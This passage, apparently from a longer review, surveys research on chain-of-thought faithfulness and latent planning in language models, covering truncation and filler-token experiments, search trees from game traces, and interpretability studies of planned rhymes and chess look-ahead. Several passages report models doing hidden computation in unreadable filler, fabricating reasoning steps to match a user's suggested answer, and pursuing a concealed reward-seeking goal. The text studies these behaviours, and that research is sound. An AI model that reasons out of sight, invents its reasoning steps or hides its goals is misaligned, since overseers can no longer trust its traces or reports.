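Interfering with a trace is a more direct way to find out whether it matters. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made it answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so the reasoning could add little.

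The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so in this case the text clearly drove the answer.

Larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that this reasoning was less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that they tested only one family of models. The lower dependence may also have a harmless explanation, since a more capable model can answer more questions without reasoning, and removing the reasoning may then leave its answer unchanged.

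Difficulty matters for newer models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points and asked for an answer. They compared these answers with what another model could tell from the reasoning written so far. On general-knowledge questions, the interrupted models often gave their eventual answer near the start, while the text still read as if they were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the answer and the text developed together, and for DeepSeek-R1 they matched almost exactly. Passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden realisation occurred almost entirely in responses where its internal confidence also shifted a great deal, so they are not just a habit of style.

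In many reasoning traces, the answer becomes settled at one sentence. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found this sentence by forcing the model to answer after every step. One of Google's Gemma models typically settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often went on to hedge and recheck, but this had hardly any effect on the answer.

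Scalena and colleagues tested the two parts separately by changing some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Before the answer settled | After it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text evidently matters more, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers removed the later text when they corrupted the earlier part, but kept the earlier text intact when they corrupted the later part, so the model could recover the right numbers only in the second case. The last figure shows that later text can still do harm. A model that has settled on an answer may change it if enough of the following text contradicts it.

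### Steps that matter and steps that only look important

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps without altering the text. They had the model continue from each point in a trace 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer. If including the next step raises that share from 52% to 94%, the step has made a large difference.

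Those figures come from a real geometry problem. The model checked whether it had misplaced one of the points and found a sign error. Earlier in the same trace, it had checked whether it had set up the problem incorrectly, which had no effect. A reader would have had little reason to expect one check to matter more than the other.

When Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, ran with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of the steps it wrote had a clear effect on its answer. AI judges were poor at identifying these steps from the text. When the final answer was correct, even judges trained to find them reached only 10% to 20% of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls steps with minimal effect on the answer "decorative".

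However, a step without a measurable effect may still be necessary. Suppose a model almost always works out the first part of a logical formula correctly. Its chance of success is high both before and after it writes that part, so the step has no measurable effect, even though a mistake there would have ruined the answer. For the same reason, one of the paper's conclusions is too strong. Du and colleagues found that reasoning mode helped mainly by producing more responses with a high chance of success from the first step, and concluded that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began. But they calculated that chance by letting the model write the rest of its reasoning, so it may succeed reliably because of the reasoning it has yet to write.

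Deleting steps has a similar weakness as a test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models can often recover the right answer after losing an important step, because the same information appears elsewhere in their reasoning.

Du and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a hint to the prompt, using 100 stories in which the model had to judge whether the narrator had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that affected the answer. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did. The hint had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began. Hint tests therefore tend to study written reasoning where it has the least effect, so their results are a poor guide to its role in hard problems.

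### Replacing the text with dots

Lanham and colleagues tested whether written reasoning could help a model regardless of its content, since each extra token gives the network another forward pass of computation. They replaced their model's reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy over answering immediately.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can nevertheless learn to use dots. They trained a very small one to decide whether a list of three-digit codes contains three whose digits in each place add up to a number ending in 0. The codes 752, 221 and 137 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1, 5 + 2 + 3 and 2 + 1 + 7 all equal 10. On lists of 12 codes, the model scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them.

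The model learned to use the dots only after seeing worked solutions made of many small sums that it could do in any order. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, or from examples containing only dots. Pfau and colleagues expected the language models of the time to gain little from filler, since ordinary text seldom breaks problems down in this way.

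Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that combine three facts, from 18% to 34%, by having it count to 300 before answering. Brauer's group tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on problems such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death or solving a short chain of equations. The prompts included examples that also contained filler.

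| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a number to a remembered fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Adding two remembered facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Adding two remembered facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as one would expect if the models were using filler to work on the question. To check this, Brauer and colleagues took the numbers the network had stored while processing the dots in one problem and copied them into another. In the chains of equations, this changed the answer 35% of the time. It produced the other problem's answer only 6% of the time, but generally made that answer much more likely. The dots therefore carried information about the particular problem, although a person reading them could not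 see it.

These experiments show that a model can do useful computation while writing text that doesn't describe it, but not that dots can replace written reasoning in general. Pfau and colleagues point out that filler lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but doesn't increase the number of dependent steps it can take. Dots would therefore not be enough to track an unlimited series of cup swaps. Many plans are similar, because each step often depends on what the previous one changed.

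### From reasoning traces to search trees

None of these tests focused on looking ahead. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Sixing Chen, Ji-An Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the future moves a model writes about influence the move it makes. The study used the same four-in-a-row game researchers had used to measure how far ahead people look. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to play it from memory.

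Twenty-seven models played in a tournament. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, release only summaries of their proprietary models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 models whose full reasoning text was available. These included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, the last of which entered twice, at medium and high reasoning effort. The 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces.

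GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree, a diagram of the moves under consideration. Suppose a model writes that it could play in the centre or the corner, and that if it plays in the centre, the opponent might block on the left or the right. The tree has a branch for each of the model's two moves, and the centre branch divides into the opponent's two replies. Its breadth is two, and its depth is also two because the opponent's reply counts as a step. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves that the trace explicitly considered, not descriptions of pieces already on the board.

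To check GPT-5's trees, a person drew trees for 140 traces by hand. The hand-drawn tree and GPT-5's had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. Most of the mismatched pairs differed by a single move. GPT-5 missed more of the deepest moves than of the first ones, but it also wrongly added about as many deep moves as it missed.

In their written reasoning, the models did not look far ahead. Their average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 across models, compared with an estimated four to six for people. The size of this gap is uncertain. Sixing Chen and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different methods, since researchers inferred human depth from people's choices but read the models' depth from their text. The human estimate is also probably too high, and a model may consider moves it never writes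 down.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at its high setting, and since the network was the same at both settings, the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement. To separate the effects of depth and breadth, the researchers regressed each model's win rate on both. The coefficient for breadth was 0.075 (*p* = 0.0025), so models that considered more first moves won more games. The coefficient for depth was −0.015 (*p* = 0.82), which is indistinguishable from zero. But models that searched widely also tended to search deeply, and with so few models the regression could have missed a modest benefit of depth.

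### Three ways to choose from the same tree

A tree shows which moves a model wrote about, but not how the model used them. Sixing Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree and checked which rule best predicted the models' choices. All the rules start with a score, *h*, that counts patterns of pieces in a position. The program that modelled human players also started with such a score.

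The myopic rule scores the position right after each possible first move and ignores everything later. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the continuation that is best for them. The discounted rule mixes the two. When the opponent is about to move, the value *V* of a position is:

*V* = (1 − γ) · *h* + γ · (the lowest *V* among the positions the opponent can move to)

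On the model's own turn, the formula uses the highest *V* instead. The weight γ ranges from 0, which gives the myopic rule, to 1, which gives the full-tree rule.

In the following invented example, the model has considered three first moves and two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the model.

| First move | Score right after it | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Discounted value, γ = 0.5 | Full-tree value |
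|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −5 or 4 | **5** | 0 | −5 |
| B | 3 | 1 or 3 | 3 | **2** | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 or 6 | 0 | 1 | **2** |

The myopic rule selects A, which looks best at first but allows a damaging reply. The full-tree rule selects C, because even the opponent's best reply leaves a good position. With γ = 0.5, B has the highest discounted value of the three, at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. A player who wrote out this whole tree and then chose A would have described the damaging reply and still allowed it.

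The researchers turned these values into probabilities and fitted the scores to each model's choices. One model had too few usable trees. For each of the other 13, the myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In people, by contrast, a rule that searched the tree predicted the moves better.

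The score could have skewed this result, since researchers had designed its patterns to explain human play. So Sixing Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general score based on how many pieces each player had in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted all 13 models better. But γ was no longer close to zero for three of them, and reached 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, so at least some models may give deeper moves a little weight.

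"Myopic" also makes the models sound more short-sighted than they were. The score includes the opponent's threats, so a player following the myopic rule will often block three in a row without working through what would happen otherwise. Models that gave these threats more weight won more games. Recognising a threat is a form of foresight, but it doesn't require a search through future moves, just as an experienced driver brakes for a ball in the road without imagining each step that might follow.

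### Deleting the lookahead

The researchers also edited the traces of three models, because a rule can predict a choice without identifying its cause. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the first move it concerned and how far ahead the reasoning went. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave the model what remained and asked for its move again. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not copy it.

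| What the researchers deleted | How often the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Only the final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also everything about the largest branch the model had not chosen | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that considered only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that considered only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

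Deleting the text about the chosen move often changed the choice, while deleting the text about a rejected alternative almost never did. Most of this effect came from paragraphs that discussed only the first move. Once the researchers had restored those, restoring the text about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

This experiment has a weakness that the prediction rules do not have. The model wrote the whole trace before it was edited, then chose a new move without reasoning again. Suppose the model had worked through three replies and then written that the centre looked strong. The researchers would delete the three replies but might keep the verdict, since it mentions only a first move. The model could then choose the centre because of lookahead that had been deleted. If this happened often, though, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it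 did.

Two of the models also kept the same move more than 60% of the time after everything about it was removed from their written reasoning. They may have relied on their description of the board, or recognised the move as good in a single pass. On these turns, even the shallow part of the written search was not strictly necessary.

The study covers only one game, in which recognizing patterns helps a lot. The result may not carry over to problems such as sliding-tile puzzles, where the newest models find solutions dozens of moves long. The study also relies on AI systems to extract the trees and label the paragraphs, although both did well in checks against human readers. The leading proprietary models played in the tournament but were left out of the analysis because their full traces were unavailable. Those models also date from 2025, so the study does not show how the strongest models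 of late 2026 use what they write.

### Text that looks like planning and text that does planning

A trace that describes future steps and compares where they lead looks like planning. It is actually part of the model's planning if the description of later steps changes which step the model takes first. For example, the woman who is moving might note that her new landlord will want proof of income, and therefore ask her employer for a start date before she looks at flats. The note is then part of her planning. If she would have phoned her employer first anyway, it only looks like planning.

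By this standard, the four-in-a-row traces contained a little planning and more text that only looked like planning. The written comparison of first moves affected the choice, but the exploration of replies and counter-replies mostly did not. Sixing Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to combine information scattered over a long text, may have learned to rely on obvious threats, or may work out distant positions so unreliably that ignoring them is sensible. The last explanation would justify the short-sighted choices but not writing out the later moves.

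*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating written reasoning as the state of a computation, which holds what the next step needs, rather than as a log of earlier steps. Similarly, a shopping list shows what to buy but not how anyone decided on dinner, and many different decisions could have led to the same list. On this view, written reasoning can be essential to the answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it.

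A stricter test of planning would change the lookahead instead of deleting it. Researchers could edit only the opponent's reply to the chosen move, so that it wins the game, and see whether the model switches to another move. The model should switch if it used the lookahead to choose its move, but not if it had only written the lookahead down. Lanham and colleagues applied the same principle when they altered percentages, and the model followed the altered figure.

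Text can also help a model do computation that the text doesn't show. In the filler experiments, the models used strings of dots to work on arithmetic. A model might similarly look several moves ahead in its activations and write down only the move it prefers. Neither the search trees nor the deletions could detect this, because both start from what the model wrote.

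## Looking inside the network for plans

To find a plan that a model has not written down, researchers have to examine its activations. They often start by training a probe, a small model that reads a particular piece of information from the activations. If a probe can predict which word a model will write eight words from now, the model may already have chosen that word, but a probe can also succeed when there is no plan.

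### Why a predictable future is not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word from a model does not establish planning. They use an example like the following. A model always counts in twos, writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it reaches 6, a probe can easily predict that it will write 12 three numbers later, although the model only ever adds two to the latest number. Probes can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

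Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation does. The model must have an internal representation of a particular word or idea that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word at some point beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

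In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches the word "Texas". The representation meets the forward condition if removing it stops the model from writing "Austin". But it does not meet the backward condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The backward condition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by planning, because the goal has to affect the steps that lead up to it. To test for this, researchers need a causal intervention in which they change the model's representation of the goal and see whether the words leading up to it change too.

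### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from a two-line poem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

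The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret individually because each is usually involved in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Claude's computation using 30 million features. Only a small share of the features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as rabbits or rhymes. The researchers traced which features led to the word "rabbit", then checked the result by changing the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

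Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

This is causal evidence because the experiment changed only the representation and kept the prompt the same. The change also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that lead to phrases such as "like a", and the comparison disappeared when the "rabbit" features were removed. The representation therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, whereas a look-up table like Block's could produce the same couplet without such a representation. The timing also fits a plan, since making the same changes at other tokens had no effect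 on the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues then added features for "rabbit" or "green" while Claude wrote 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". This shows that Claude can write towards a word someone else chose, but the suppression experiment is better evidence that it was already relying on a word of its own. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the others, or it may have had plans that the features didn't capture.

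Claude also worked backwards when asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but its features showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning led to the new one. On a similar problem with the square root of 64, which Claude could calculate, it got 8 for the root whatever answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, a goal shaped the earlier steps, but the user supplied the goal and Claude made up the steps.

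### Steps that never become text

A model can also reason in several steps without planning ahead or writing down the steps. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Before it wrote "Austin", features for Texas became active, although neither the question nor the answer mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

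Claude was therefore using "Texas" as an intermediate step, but it also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", perhaps because the two words often appear together. The answer was the next word, so the example does not involve planning ahead. It does show that a model can take an intermediate step silently, without necessarily forming a sentence, whereas Bubeck used words to work out that the total had to rise by fourteen.

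This kind of unwritten reasoning can be unreliable. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the combined answer. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. One possible reason for such failures, suggested by research that Lindsey and colleagues cite, is that a network completes the first step only after passing the layers that could carry out the second.

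### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the simplest possible plans in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", a model needs some idea of the noun that will follow. In another task, the number of dogs fell from five to one, and the model had to write "there is" rather than "there are" before giving the number.

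All the models were good at choosing "a", which is far more common in English than "an". The two smallest always chose "a", even before a vowel. The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and only the 14-billion model did so more than 80% of the time. The smaller models could make mistakes even when they had worked out the answer. In the counting task, they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", giving the number without having used it to choose the verb.

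In the 14-billion model, a feature for accountants promoted features for saying "accountant", which in turn promoted "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in examples the model had got right, it became less likely to choose "an". Raising them to five times their usual level in examples it had got wrong made it much more likely to choose "an". The boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion models, which suggests that these models have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

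Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". A model that writes "a" by default doesn't need a plan to get these cases right, so a correct "a" is very weak evidence of planning.

The word "accountant" often follows "an", so its feature might have promoted "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed while they changed the planning features. The effect became much weaker, so the planning features must have worked partly through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is a less plausible explanation of "is 1".

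These results meet both conditions of the definition, though only just, since the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects.

### Couplets in open models

Rhyming requires a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. But it seemed to begin most second lines with little planning for how they would end. Near the end of the line, features that track line length became active and caused the network to attend to the end of the first line. It then retrieved the sound it had to match.

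To test for planning, the researchers weakened the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, not far below their normal rhyming rate, which is evidence of forward planning. The researchers then removed the last word of each second line and had the model supply it again while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about as often from the original second line as from the one it had written when pushed towards the new rhyme. So the new wording did not make the rhyme easier to reach, which backward planning should have done.

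There were some exceptions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for saying "night" was occasionally active before the model wrote "in the night", which looks like a plan for a short phrase rather than a whole line. When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models in rare cases adapted the preceding words to fit the boosted word.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some also from the Qwen-3 family. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations at a single token. In one poem, the first line ended in "brick" and the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards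 words that rhyme with "pain", it ended the line with "sun and rain" instead.

The test for backward planning removed the first line of the poem and the last word of the second. A model that saw only "And stood for years, enduring every" could not know that the missing word should rhyme with "brick". If it still tended to supply a word with the right rhyme, the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. All the models, even those with a billion parameters, supplied a rhyming word more often than chance.

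In the backward tests, Maar and colleagues checked whether the wording alone made the rhyme more likely, while Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme. A push strong enough to produce the rhyme from almost any line could hide a small contribution from the wording. But Maar and colleagues would count a line as planned even if only its last few words led to the rhyme, as in the change from "every trick" to "sun and rain". In Gemma 2 9B, the model they examined most closely, the components that carried the rhyme forward also mattered mostly near the end of the line. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with plans that cover a short phrase.

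Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a stricter definition of planning. The model had to represent a specific future word, and suppressing that representation had to change the next word and at least one later word, and remove the planned word altogether. They gave the carrot line to a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no representation met the criteria. The model had features for the sounds in "grab it" and for the idea of compulsion in "had to", and these seem to have combined to produce "habit" only when it reached the last word.

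A model that stores a rhyming sound but not a specific word could pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail this one. Neither definition is wrong, since people also plan at different levels of detail. A poet might know only that a line has to rhyme with "light", and then choose between "night" and "sight" while writing it.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Claude represented the planned word at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for planned rhymes at the same position in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on ordinary text, but these predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better, even though it was also about eight tokens ahead on average. The signal was generally stronger in larger models.

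Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied the activations at a single token from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the first line from the other run.

| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
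|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break. About halfway through its layers, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, mainly through five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the other large models, a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break, but that information had almost no effect on what they wrote.

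The figures for the last word are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem. Copying the activations for "fear" over those for "fright" is much like changing the word itself, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that. It could do so without planning, by attending to "fear" when it reaches the end of the second line. Gemma-3-27B has at least moved the rhyme information to a separate position before it starts that line. But Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment tests the forward condition and not the backward one.

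Size does not explain these differences, since Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Training may matter, but Ma and Rui do not know why the Gemma model differs. Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which suggests that the pattern depends on model family as well as scale.

### Code, grammar and mazes

Whether a given model plans can depend on the task. Nainani and colleagues also tested their small Gemma model on 60 simple programming problems that it could solve, and found that it planned in some places and improvised in others. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second value. Python counts from 0, so the correct code refers to that value with a 1, a few tokens after a comma. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket instead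 of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

This looks like backward planning, because the comma is useful only if an instruction about how to sort comes after it. But the plan is again short, and the model may have learned this pattern from the many similar programs in its training data, in which case it would not have needed to work out what the sorting required.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks by training small models from scratch, some on an artificial grammar and others on finding a route through a network of numbered points. They compressed the models' activations into a limited set of codes, then measured how much the codes from before the answer had in common with the codes at each later token. The measure they used is mutual information:

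I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is how often code *a*, from before the answer, occurs together with code *b*, from a later token, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each code occurs overall. If the two codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), so every logarithm and the total are zero. The total rises as one code becomes more useful for predicting the other.

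In the grammar task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but in the route task it stayed high for later points. On short routes, the early activations were more informative about the second point along the way than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models do something similar to a person who solves a maze by starting from the exit.

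Each map had two correct routes and one decoy that did not reach the goal. When a model took one correct route, its early activations still contained information about the other. On short routes, they contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, which this model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45.

The unused route may be a sign that the model compared alternatives before choosing. But a model might also register that certain points connect to the goal just by reading the map, without comparing the two routes. The researchers did not alter the activations, so their results do not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information to compare tasks, not as a direct measure of planning.

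Hanna and Ameisen suggest why models might plan in some tasks and not in others. A network has limited capacity, and training favours whatever reduces its prediction errors most. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly, whereas couplets are rare. Ordinary training also does little to penalise a lack of foresight. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. In route-finding, by contrast, the first step is hard to predict without knowing where the route leads.

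### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Plans are easier to identify in a game, because researchers can work out in advance what a good plan would contain. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in a single forward pass. Each square of the board has its own activations, much like a token in a language model, so the researchers knew where to look for a future move.

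"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The first move seems to just lose a knight unless the player thinks ahead to the rook's move to h4.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that affected the best move. They then copied the activations of one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the square where White's second move would land had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For even the most important of the unrelated squares, the effect was equivalent to lowering it only to about 37%.

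They also found a component that often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the probability of the correct move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could identify White's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one on an untrained copy of the network. Unlike the probes on language models' line breaks, this probe found information that the interventions had shown to matter.

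Leela's choice of the first move thus depends on a representation of a later move. This makes it more likely that the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's assessments, which is similar to Leela in design and strength, also looks ahead internally. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and tested only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this varies greatly with the position.

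A network can also find a better move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Someone who judged only by the move played would wrongly conclude that the network had not found the better one.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, without a built-in planning program. They used probes to find the agent's plans, followed how the plans developed, and confirmed that changing them changed the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared during training at around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards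 from the goal at the same time.

These game-playing systems are the clearest evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to. Like Deep Blue, though, Leela can only play chess, so its planning is not a sign of general intelligence.

### From a line of verse to a day's work

The plans that researchers have found in language models mostly cover a few words, and Leela's cover a few moves. A plan for a rhyme lasts about eight tokens, while an agent working on a large program may write many thousands. The best public models of November 2026 had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in METR's tests.

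Text could connect short latent plans to long-horizon planning. If an agent keeps its long plan in notes, as Gemini did when it played Pokémon, latent planning only has to shape the next sentence or line of code. An agent could do a great deal this way while holding only a short plan in its activations.

Longer latent plans are also possible in principle. Later forward passes can use activations from earlier tokens, which is how the representation of "rabbit" at the line break affected the end of the line. A representation could therefore influence everything a model writes while the token where it formed remains in the context window.

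An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows that an unwritten goal can at least affect many different tasks. Other researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this goal. The training documents described quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these quirks was active in all 100 conversations tested, whatever the subject. The model often added such verses without being directly trained to do so. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the relevant features in one example, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

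This goal was persistent, but the model could pursue it without a series of steps, only by recognising an opportunity in the current conversation. None of these studies shows a language model holding an unwritten plan with several dependent steps over hours of work, or combining many short latent plans into a long one. They also do not show that models with stronger latent planning have longer time horizons. Researchers could begin to test this by suppressing a goal in an agent's activations while leaving its notes intact, and seeing how much of its later work changes.

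### What the tools can miss

Failing to find a plan is weak evidence that there isn't one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their features reproduce Claude's computation imperfectly, and the method does not explain why the network attends to one earlier token rather than another. If the features leave out a planned word, the model will seem to have improvised even though it planned.

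Interventions can also overstate a representation's role. To change a rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied some features by 7 and others by −3, pushing them beyond their normal range. A model may respond to such a strong signal even if it makes little use of the same representation in ordinary writing. Suppressing a representation at its natural location, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", is better evidence of what the model normally does, particularly when the result is another sensible line. If the text becomes incoherent, the intervention may just have damaged the network. Nainani and colleagues left such cases out of their counts.

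The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of only tens of words. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words, and an agent may produce many of them in a day. Probes and simpler interventions take less work, but researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for, which is easy with a rhyme but much harder with a plan for a research project.

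The models researchers have studied are also much weaker than the best ones now in use. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and most of the other language models here are open for anyone to examine and have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models that solve sliding-tile puzzles dozens of moves long or complete a day's programming are not among them.

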